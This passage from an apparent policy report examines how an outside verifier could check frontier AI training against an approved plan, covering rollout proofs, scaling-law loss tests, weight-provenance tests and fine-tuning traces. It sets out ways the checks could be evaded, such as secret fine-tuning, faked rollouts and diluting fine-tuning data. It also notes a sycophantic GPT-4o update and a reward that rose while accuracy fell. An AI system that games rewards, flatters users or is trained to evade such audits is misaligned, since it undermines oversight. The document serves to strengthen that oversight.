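| Web pages | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies | Address and hash of every page |
| Proportions | Not required | Token count for each source |
| Removed content | General description of measures against illegal content | Filter, scores and decisions |
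| Synthetic text | Models that generated it | Also the prompts and the text |

The example plan's 20 trillion tokens and a total of 40 trillion would both fall in the top range. The Commission left out the exact mix partly to protect trade secrets. It designed the summary mainly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and under the law the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed.

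The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the summary template correctly, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office will not check whether the developer used specific content, but a verifier with the full lineage records could compare them with the summary. If a domain appears in the public list but not in the records, at least one of them is wrong.

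## Checking reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The stages after pretraining are the hardest to check. The developer cannot submit rollouts in advance, and a fine-tuning run as short as 26 minutes can change the model's behaviour without noticeably raising FLOP totals.

Checkers also have many runs to follow. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes repeated rounds in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the developer trains on the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A developer can therefore set a limit on the number of rounds in the plan, but can't predict how many the model will need.

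A verifier who confirms the pretraining learns little about what the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning did. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o.

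### Reinforcement learning's share of the computation

DeepSeek's R1 is a past example of a reasoning model trained with relatively little compute. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company reported that the training cost $294,000 and took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the chip-hours used to train R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3.

Later models used much more reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models cost $2.6 million, about nine times R1's cost. This training raised the model's score on a software engineering test from 58.4 to 72.6. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. In the example plan, reinforcement learning is a sixth of the total, a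 share between R1's and Composer's.

Anthropic has published an upper limit on training compute for most of its recent models, but not the share used for reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this includes reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could still account for almost any share of the total.

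The compute budget for reinforcement learning also has to cover several kinds of work. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds up the computation for generating rollouts, updating the weights and running any reward model that grades the rollouts. For MiMo's larger model, generation took 43.8% of the total, weight updates 43.5% and grading 12.7%. *Thomson* (2026) reports computation by the European Commission's hardware method and counts 32 grading chips separately throughout each reinforcement-learning stage.

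*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also includes a reference model, usually an older copy of the model that keeps the new one from drifting too far. This adds another 2 FLOP per weight and token, so the example plan's budget covers 2.4 trillion tokens of rollouts instead of 3 trillion, before counting any grading.

Chip-hours are a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning took place. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning. The compute accounting for the example plan gave reinforcement learning 8.6 days at 40% utilisation. The same work would take 17 days at 20% and 69 days at 5%. A developer that achieved 20% but claimed 5% could hide more than seven weeks of other work on the whole cluster, so the verifier has to measure utilisation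 separately for this stage.

### One step and the records it should leave

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe reinforcement learning in unusual detail. They trained a model with 32 billion weights to solve mathematics and coding problems, using rollouts from volunteers' computers around the world. One step went as follows:

1. The system chose 256 problems and gave each a target length for the model's reasoning.
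2. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, or 4,096 rollouts in all.
3. A program checked each mathematical answer or ran tests on the code. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the target length.
4. The system compared each score with the others for the same problem by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers were correct, and ignoring length, each correct one would get about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
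5. The optimizer made the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. It did this in eight updates, with 512 rollouts in each.
6. The training cluster sent the new weights to the computers that generate rollouts.

If all 16 answers to a problem got the same score, the comparison gave zero and the model learned nothing from them. The system discarded such groups and kept generating until it had a full batch. This helps explain why generation took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, although it takes only a third as much per token. A plan that lists only the answers used for training would leave out much of the computation.

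To check a step like this later, the verifier needs these records:

| Record | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|
| Version of each environment, with its tasks and tools | Confirms that the tasks were the approved ones |
| Scoring code and settings | Recalculates the scores |
| Grader model's weights, instructions and exact inputs | Repeats the grading and sees what information the grader received |
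| Every rollout, including discarded ones, with its random seed and score | Checks the text, and looks for selective deletion |
| Hash of the weights that wrote each part of a rollout | Confirms where the text came from |
| Branch history from the base model to the release | Finds missing or undeclared training |

The scores are the easiest part to check, because a mathematical answer is still right or wrong months later and recalculating scores from stored text needs few AI chips. Recalculating them can also reveal small mistakes with large effects. If someone had typed 0.003 instead of 0.0003 in INTELLECT-2's length penalty, an answer 1,000 tokens off target would have lost 3 points, three times what a correct answer earns. Scores from a grader model are harder to repeat, especially if the developer rented the grader from another company that has since withdrawn it.

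Some engineers already keep this kind of record for their own use. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) links every reported number to a run manifest, a file that describes the run that produced it. But Verma's runs used only one or a few chips.

Storing the example plan's rollouts would not be a serious obstacle, since 2.4 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each take up about 10 terabytes, less than four full checkpoints. Saving the weights at every step would take much more space. If rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens and the steps were as large as INTELLECT-2's, the run would have about 59,000 steps. The saved weights, without the optimizer's state, would then take up about 23 petabytes, or roughly €420,000 in hard drives at the price used earlier. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights because disk space was limited. A developer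 could save one version in a hundred and rebuild the others by rerunning the updates, provided that this gives exactly the same results.

### Following the branches

The branch history is a family tree of model weights. Each entry needs the hash of the parent weights (or of both parents, for a merged model), the training data and code, the hash of the result, and the reason the developer kept or dropped it. The verifier starts from the released model and follows the hashes back to the base model. A gap in the chain means some training is missing from the record.

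Discarded branches can matter even if none of their weights survive. Suppose a developer trains a branch with a forbidden reward, uses it to generate a million answers, deletes it and fine-tunes the approved model on those answers. The released model's chain of hashes would be complete, yet the forbidden branch would have shaped its behaviour. The verifier could detect this only by tracing the fine-tuning answers to the model that generated them, so the tree has to include discarded branches and the data records have to link the answers to their branch in the tree.

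A company-wide log would help catch branches missing from the tree. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database of every workload, with the user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. Their purpose is instead to show how much of a company's computation goes to improving AI capabilities, and they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In the example plan, 6% of the total would be enough for more than 170 fine-tuning runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so the individual entries would be more useful to the verifier than the totals.

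### Why a rollout is hard to repeat

A verifier who gives the same model the same problem will usually get a different answer, because the software chooses each token partly at random. Saving the random seed fixes only part of this, because rounding differences can still change which token is chosen, and after one different token the rest of the answer may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness turned off and produced 80 different answers.

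The developer's own software has a similar problem. One program, often called the rollout engine, generates text quickly, while another does the training, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token from the same weights. The size of each weight update depends on those probabilities. Jaghouar and colleagues found the rollout engine's probabilities too unstable, so they recalculated them on the training cluster. In mixture-of-experts models, a small difference can send a token to a different expert. Verma describes a case in which compressing the weights for generation caused this.

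MiMo's developers deal with the mismatch by recording some of the choices made during generation, including the shortlist of tokens the engine could choose from, and reusing them in training. They do this to keep training stable, but a verifier could use the same logs to repeat the step.

The model may also change while it is writing. Long answers hold up a step, because most of the chips finish early and have to wait. With partial rollouts, the developer pauses the unfinished answers, updates the weights and lets the new version continue from where the old one stopped. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, measured the effect on a model with 8 billion weights:

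| Method | Chip-days | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for every answer to finish | 98.1 | 57.3 |
| Partial rollouts | 51.6 | 45.9 |
| Partial rollouts with RollVerify | 57.5 | 57.2 |

RollVerify compares the probabilities that the old and new weights assign to each token. Where they differ too much, it discards the rest of the answer and regenerates it with the new weights. It also turns off partial rollouts if it is discarding too much text. The rollout method can therefore change during the run, so the plan has to state the rule for switching. The plan should also treat partial rollouts as more than an engineering detail, because without RollVerify they lowered the model's score by more than 11 points.

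A verifier also needs more compute to check an answer written by several versions of the model. Suppose four versions each wrote a quarter of the answer, and each reread everything before its own part. The verifier has to process one quarter with the first version, two with the second, three with the third and all four with the last, which adds up to 2.5 times the length of the answer.

### Checking which weights wrote a rollout

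The verifier can check a finished rollout by feeding it through the claimed weights and seeing whether the model's internal numbers fit. This is much faster than generating the text again because the chips can process all of the tokens at once.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) is such a check. Before choosing a token, the model produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smallest model tested. Every 32 tokens, TOPLOC picks the 128 largest, since rounding affects large numbers least, and packs them into a 258-byte proof. The verifier recalculates the numbers and compares them. The proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

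In tests of TOPLOC across different chips and software, honest proofs had at most 28 mismatches, while adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67. The tests used models with 8 to 70 billion weights and also covered swapped models and 16-bit numbers used in place of 32-bit ones. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. Telling 8-bit from 16-bit generation may be harder, because the margin between them was small in preliminary experiments.

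INTELLECT-2 used the method in practice. Making the proofs slowed generation by about 1%, and checking a submission usually took less than a minute because the validators checked only a random part of it. A volunteer whose submission failed was removed from the run.

But a proof of this kind shows only that the claimed model could have processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that running any text through the right model produces perfect fingerprints, so a developer could pass off a person's writing, or another model's, as rollouts. INTELLECT-2 partly guarded against this by checking how likely the model was to choose each token, because text from a smaller model contains many tokens that the larger one would rarely choose. It also required volunteers to derive their choice of problems from a fixed seed, so that they couldn't pick easy ones.

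Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the random choices too. A common way to choose a token is to give every candidate a score, add a random number to each score and pick the candidate with the highest total. A verifier with the seed can regenerate the random numbers and predict the choice. In their tests, the predicted token matched the recorded one more than 98% of the time. When the two differ, the method measures how far the recorded token's total fell below the predicted token's, and averages this over many tokens.

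The developer only has to keep the seeds, and the verifier needs one pass through the text. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the method reliably detected weights compressed to 4 bits, or a wrong seed, from about 100–500 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, usually took 1,000–5,000 tokens to detect. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, stores fingerprints like TOPLOC's but needs 25–75% less data, and it detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. It has the same weakness with invented text as TOPLOC.

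Differences in hardware made Token-DiFR less sensitive. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the data came from several types of chip. Using the same chips and software as the original run solved this.

### Applying these checks to the example plan

All of these methods require the weights, so the verifier would run them on the small trusted cluster described for replay. Passing every rollout through the example model once would take about 9.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 27 days on 1,024 H100s at 40% utilisation. Checking 1% of the rollouts would take less than seven hours.

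However, INTELLECT-2's arrangement does not directly apply to a frontier developer. INTELLECT-2 trusted its training cluster and needed to check only its volunteers' work, but a frontier developer controls both training and rollout generation. The developer could secretly fine-tune the model between two steps, record the altered weights as the next version and use them to generate the following rollouts. Those rollouts would pass both TOPLOC and DiFR, because the recorded weights did generate them. To catch this, the verifier has to repeat the update and check whether the stored rollouts and scores produce the next version.

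It therefore makes sense to pick whole steps at random and check all their rollouts, scores and updates. Fully checking 1% of the steps, including the reference model, would take about 33 hours on the same chips, not counting the time to load the weights and repeat any grading. If the developer had altered 1% of the steps, a random sample of 590 of the 59,000 would almost certainly include at least one altered step. If it had altered only ten, the chance would be about 10%, even though those ten steps would contain about 400 million tokens.

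If each rollout has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest step of 4,096 rollouts would produce about 41 of them. A failed check should therefore lead to a second test, as in replay.

Small changes to the weights are a more basic problem. Ong and colleagues say that slight updates from fine-tuning are much harder to detect than a different model, and Karvonen and colleagues did not include a lightly retrained copy among the faults they introduced. Consecutive versions of a model in reinforcement learning differ by this kind of update. A rollout from the wrong version, or from a secret variant of the right one, might therefore pass the check.

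Another gap involves speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. TOPLOC can't detect when someone has used the small model's text without having the large model check it properly. Karvonen and colleagues have proposed a way to verify speculative decoding but haven't tested it.

A domestic regulator may find it simpler to require exact repeats. Karvonen and colleagues cite work showing that special software can remove much of the variation when the model, program and chip stay the same. The verifier could then look for identical tokens instead of setting statistical limits. The plan would have to require this from the start.

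### Departures that developers have disclosed

Developers have reported some errors that these records would expose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes the simplest one. Tests on early versions showed that the model was too willing to follow harmful instructions from the companies deploying it. Anthropic traced this partly to the accidental omission of a fine-tuning dataset meant to prevent such behaviour. An outside verifier could have found the omission without AI chips, by comparing the list of planned datasets with the hashes in the training log.

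OpenAI's postmortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that this had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automated tests and trials with users looked good, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update, saw that the model had become noticeably more flattering, and began withdrawing it within days. A verifier with a list of permitted reward sources would have spotted the new one immediately, but the records would not have shown that it would make the model flatter people.

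The same list could have missed the chain-of-thought error at Anthropic, which lay in what the scoring program received.

Even a careful replay can miss a software fault. Jaghouar and colleagues found that torch.compile, a tool that generates faster code for the chips, made their models collapse late in training. They suspected a single bad piece of generated code. When they trained a small model with and without the tool, only the run without it stayed stable, so they turned it off everywhere. A verifier who repeated the faulty steps with the same software would probably have reproduced the fault and found a perfect match. Turning off the tool would still have been visible in the configuration files, and would have needed an amendment to the plan.

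Errors in a rollout engine can be just as hard to notice. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's customer-facing service that went undetected for weeks. It sometimes stopped the model from choosing the most likely token, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The same bug in a rollout engine would train the model on text it would rarely have written on its own. Token-DiFR is well suited to finding such a bug, as long as the verifier uses a separate, trusted copy of the software. On a model with 8 billion weights, it detected a simulated bug that affected only 1% of tokens.

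A run can also go wrong without departing from the plan. Verma mentions a reward that kept rising for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. Every record of such a run could match the approved tasks, scoring code and settings. The run would deviate from the plan only when the developer repaired the reward without asking for an amendment.

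## What the finished model reveals about its training

A developer can edit its logs much more easily than it can remove the effects of training from a model's weights. Inspecting the finished model can contradict the developer's account, though it can't confirm that the run followed the approved plan. Membership inference tests whether particular texts were in the training data. A verifier can also check whether the model performs better than its declared training would explain, whether its weights come from the approved run, and whether a small fine-tuning run left traces in it.

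### Predicting the loss

A language model's loss falls in a fairly regular way as the developer adds weights and data. The usual formula for this, called a scaling law, is

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>,

where L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data. Researchers estimate the constants by training many smaller models and fitting the curve to the results.

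Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known version in 2022, based on more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>.

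For the example plan's 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, this gives 1.8172 + 0.0566 + 0.0284, or about 1.902. A much lower loss could mean that the developer used more data than it declared, used different data, or had the model learn from a stronger one. The table shows how the prediction changes with the amount of data.

| Pretraining data | Predicted loss | Difference from the plan |
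|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion tokens, as approved | 1.9022 | – |
| 21 trillion | 1.9017 | 0.03% |
| 40 trillion | 1.8958 | 0.3% |
| 200 trillion | 1.8860 | 0.9% |

These differences are too small to be useful. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, about five times the effect of doubling the data. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the predicted loss for the same plan is 1.820, and the gap between the two predictions is about 13 times that effect. The test is more sensitive for small models. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, doubling the data would lower the predicted loss by about 1.9%.

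The constants also depend on the training text and the tokenizer, so the verifier needs a curve for the developer's own methods. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes fitting the curve to some pilot runs, which train smaller models of the same family, and testing it on the rest. A reviewer could require pilot runs before approving the plan.

Such predictions can be accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports fitting a curve to small particle-physics models and using it to predict the losses of five larger ones to within 1%. The larger models took up to 113 times as much computation as the largest in the fit. But by Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model would need about 20 times the approved data to reach a loss 1% below the prediction for the example plan. Compute accounting would reveal that much extra data far more easily than a comparison of losses would.

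Other curves are less reliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four sets of real training results, including Llama 3's, and looked for curves that fitted them at least as well as the standard method's curve. It then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. For the same loss, the curves implied amounts of computation that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of the spread came from the standard method missing the best fit, but on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

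A verifier should use the whole range of good fits instead of a single curve, and Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that finds this range. Larger pilot runs would also help. On the verifier's 1,024 chips, a pilot run that used a three-hundredth of the example plan's pretraining computation would take a little over two days, but one that used a tenth would take more than two months.

Curves can also consistently predict too high or too low a loss. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), a standard curve overestimated the loss of the largest models tested, which had about 1 billion weights, so an honest developer's model would have looked suspiciously good when compared with the curve.

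### How better algorithms confuse the test

Better training methods lower the loss, as extra computation does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. If the verifier's curve comes from year-old models, a model whose developer declared its computation honestly could look as if it had used several times that amount.

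Pilot runs with the approved code remove much of this problem, because they benefit from the same improvements. But some improvements matter more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. A verifier who measured the advantage only at the higher loss would underestimate it for a large run.

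A developer could also exaggerate its improvements to explain away a suspicious result. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got a 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. The verifier should therefore ask for a test of the complete method.

If the verifier can see only the model's answers, it can predict benchmark scores instead of loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports an average error of less than 3 percentage points for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those used to fit the curve. However, post-training and test questions in the training data can both raise a released model's scores. The loss test avoids the effects of post-training if the verifier runs it on the last pretraining checkpoint.

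### Testing where the weights came from

A verifier also needs to know whether the released model came from the approved run. Comparing hashes can't show this if the developer has since fine-tuned or merged the model, but its weights will still resemble the original ones.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this resemblance into a statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small groups of weights that respond to different patterns. Their order is arbitrary because training starts from random weights, so there is no particular reason for unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in another that was started separately. The two units usually do resemble each other when one model was derived from the other.

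The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With four units, all four would line up by chance once in 24 tries. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units in each layer tested, so a close match by chance is practically impossible. The test combines the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models had started independently.

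Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One model had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent, an increase of 37.5%. The example plan's reinforcement learning includes at most 2.4 trillion tokens of rollouts, or 12% of its pretraining tokens, so the test should still work afterward.

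The test also didn't flag models as related when they were merely similar. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data orders. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and the p-values showed no evidence of a relationship.

A developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that matches two sets of numbers from the same units and checks whether the matches agree. It still detected the relationship after they retrained individual layers from scratch. Its results behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs, though they are not exact p-values.

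To use the test on the example plan, the verifier would compare the released model with the last pretraining checkpoint. If the test found no relationship, the developer would have to explain how the declared fine-tuning had removed the evidence of one. Finding a relationship would show only a common origin, because the test can't distinguish a model descended from the checkpoint from one that merely shares an ancestor with it. A discarded branch or a secretly fine-tuned copy would pass as easily as the approved model, so the verifier would still need the branch history. The test also treats a distilled model as independent of its teacher, so it would not reveal an undeclared teacher.

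Later tools give more detail about how models are related. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes how to distinguish models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series. *modelDNA* (2026) presents a tool that samples 100–300 megabytes of weights and gives a calibrated probability that one model descends from another, or no verdict if the evidence is unclear. For one merged model, it recovered each parent's share to within 0.011 of the published figures. This could help with merged models such as Olmo 3.

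### Testing descent without the weights

If the developer withholds the released model's weights, the verifier can still use the model's outputs, but simply comparing two models' answers is unreliable. By the measure Zhu and colleagues used, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' predictions did. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most existing methods have no statistical guarantees, and that some choose the most similar candidate even though the true parent may not be among the candidates. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses such comparisons only to suggest relationships for a more specific test to check.

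*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes a more specific test, which checks whether a model's predictions reflect the order of the training data. A second run with the same starting weights but a different data order should fail this test, though it would probably pass the weight test.

On more than 40 fine-tuned models, the data-order test gave p-values of at most 10<sup>-8</sup> in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting their original training text, so hiding a model's connection to its original training may damage the model. The tests used between 100,000 and 5 million tokens of training text per model. A version that uses only the model's answers also worked.

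The same test showed that the public training record for Pythia-2.8b-deduped is probably wrong. According to the record, the model was trained on data without duplicates, but its predictions followed the order of the version that still contained duplicates, with a p-value of 10<sup>-60</sup>.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A model that has learned from a narrow set of examples may carry signs of them even when it reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for these signs in activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. Their method works as follows:

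1. Feed 10,000 passages of ordinary text to the model from before the fine-tuning and to the fine-tuned one.
2. Record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage, and average the differences between the two models.
3. Translate the average difference into the words it most resembles.
4. Add a stronger version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and see what it writes about.

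For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When Minder and colleagues amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model gave investment tips.

They gave such results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. They tested the agent on 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, others gave bad advice or withheld a secret word, and one had learned to favor cats from lists of numbers.

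| Information available to the agent | Broad purpose identified | Score of at least 4 out of 5 for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

In a smaller test on models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when the comparison model was the base model from before any chat training. A verifier who has only the last pretraining checkpoint might therefore still detect a narrow training run added at the end of post-training.

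The traces fade if the developer mixes in other text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for identifying only the broad subject. Mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Using fewer fine-tuning examples had a similar effect. Broad chat training left little or no trace, while training for a broader field, such as a profession, left partial traces.

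The 26-minute fine-tuning run in the example plan covers about 8 billion tokens. A developer could mix in another 8 billion tokens of web text, which would extend the run to 52 minutes and might leave no readable trace of the fine-tuning. The method is therefore better at finding careless or accidental fine-tuning than fine-tuning that someone has tried to hide. These results also don't show how well it works on a model with 200 billion weights.

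### From a suspicious result to a breach

A suspicious result from one of these tests seldom proves a breach. An approved plan limits the data, computation and methods, but permitted choices can produce the same result as forbidden ones. If the activations suggest that the model was trained on virology, for example, the cause could be papers the plan excluded or an approved set of examples that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The verifier has to read the fine-tuning files to determine which.

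| Test | Access needed | Possible innocent explanation | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss is too low | Last pretraining checkpoint, pilot runs | Better methods or a poor curve | Training code, token files |
| Benchmark scores are too high | Outputs, results of pilot runs | Strong post-training | Post-training records, test questions in the data |
| Weights are related to an undeclared model | Both sets of weights | A shared, permitted ancestor | Branch history |
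| Outputs don't follow the approved data order | Outputs, log of the data order | Extensive later training | Checkpoints, replay |
| Activations suggest an undeclared subject | Weights from before and after fine-tuning | Approved examples on that subject | Fine-tuning files |

Two disputes in South Korea in January 2026 show how much the follow-up matters. Both concerned a government project to develop AI models independently. KoreaTechDesk reported that the head of the startup Sionic AI had compared Upstage's Solar Open 100B with a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. He found that their LayerNorm weights, a tiny set of scaling factors, were 96.8% similar, and suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned the Chinese model.

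The measure he used, cosine similarity, gives high scores to any two lists of similar positive numbers. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) score 0.99, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives a correlation of −1. Sionic AI made this correction in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and withdrew its earlier conclusion. The correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01, much the same as with an unrelated Microsoft model. For a model that was fine-tuned from GLM, it was about 1.0.

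According to Digital Today, Upstage showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government the day after the accusation, without waiting for statistical evidence to settle it.

The accusation against Naver Cloud ended differently. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* reported claims that the weights in the image-processing part of Naver's model were very similar to those of a Chinese model, by both cosine similarity and correlation. Naver argued that using the Chinese weights was efficient and that this part should be judged separately from the parts it had developed itself. Asia Business Daily reported that on January 15 the science ministry decided that using the weights broke the project's independence rule, and Naver failed the first evaluation.

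## How drug-safety and pathogen research check work against an approved protocol

Upstage could answer its accuser within a day because it still had its training logs and checkpoints. Laboratories that test the safety of new drugs have had to keep comparable records since 1979, whether or not anyone accuses them. Biologists who alter dangerous viruses with US government money also work under conditions that the funder sets in advance. Both fields have long compared finished work with an approved plan, and a verifier can learn as much from some of their failures as from their rules.

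### Industrial Bio-Test and the rules of 1978

Regulators mostly took safety studies on trust until the mid-1970s, according to *Development in the 1970s*, a history from RQA, a professional body for research quality. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, tested products on animals for drug and chemical companies. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* reports that the lab ran more than 35% of the toxicology tests behind many US approvals of drugs, pesticides and food additives.

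After inconsistencies appeared in the safety data, the FDA, the US drug regulator, sent an inspector, Adrian Gross, who read the laboratory's raw data as well as its reports and found incomplete data and invented records. According to OnePointe Solutions, a laboratory supplier, he found several entries marked "TBD" for animals that had rotted before anyone examined them, and later learned that it stood for "too badly decomposed". The FDA audited 867 studies and judged 618 invalid. By June 1977 the company had shredded large numbers of internal documents, which is a good reason to copy records while the work is still going on. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, reported that a federal court found three former company officials guilty in 1983 of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government.

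A wider survey found similar problems at other laboratories. The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules on December 22, 1978, and they took effect the following June. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its own version of the rules in 1981. Its members accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the work followed that version.

### From protocol to compliance statement

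The US rules, Part 58, cover the laboratory and animal studies that support an application to the FDA. Each study needs a written protocol, which the sponsor (usually the company behind the product) approves and the study director signs and dates. The FDA doesn't normally approve the protocol and may first see it together with the results. Approval of an AI training plan would be stricter, because the reviewer accepts the plan before the run begins.

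The study director is one named scientist who is responsible for the whole study. Under the FDA rule, the director must ensure that the animals or cells are the ones specified in the protocol, that somebody records unforeseen circumstances when they occur and documents the correction, and that all raw data are in the archive by the end of the study.

A frontier developer might struggle to name such a person, since different teams handle data, pretraining and post-training. The OECD principles address a similar problem in multi-site studies by having a principal investigator take charge of a delegated part of the work while the study director stays responsible for all of it. In the example plan, the heads of pretraining and post-training could sign for their own stages, and one senior person could sign for the whole run. Someone would then be responsible for noticing a missing dataset, like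 the one Anthropic accidentally left out when it fine-tuned early versions of Claude Opus 4.

Every laboratory also needs a quality assurance unit. It usually belongs to the same company, but nobody in it may work on the study it is checking. The unit inspects the work in progress, looks for departures from the protocol that nobody authorised or documented, and compares the final report with the raw data. It then signs a statement giving the dates of its inspections.

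FDA inspectors don't routinely see what the unit found. The FDA told laboratories in its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) that they didn't have to send in the unit's inspection reports, although they did have to report deviations from the rules in detail with each submission. Internal inspectors can write more frankly if the regulator won't read every note, but the regulator may never hear of a problem that the company leaves out. A similar arrangement could work for AI if the developer's internal checkers kept their notes private but the verifier could read all the underlying logs.

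Changes to the protocol need a written reason and the study director's dated signature. The OECD calls an intended change an amendment and an unintended departure a deviation. An amendment can be written before the change, but a deviation can only be recorded afterward. Hugging Face's decision to replace SmolLM3's dataloader would have needed an amendment. The bug that gave several chips the same random seed could only have been recorded as a deviation after someone found it.

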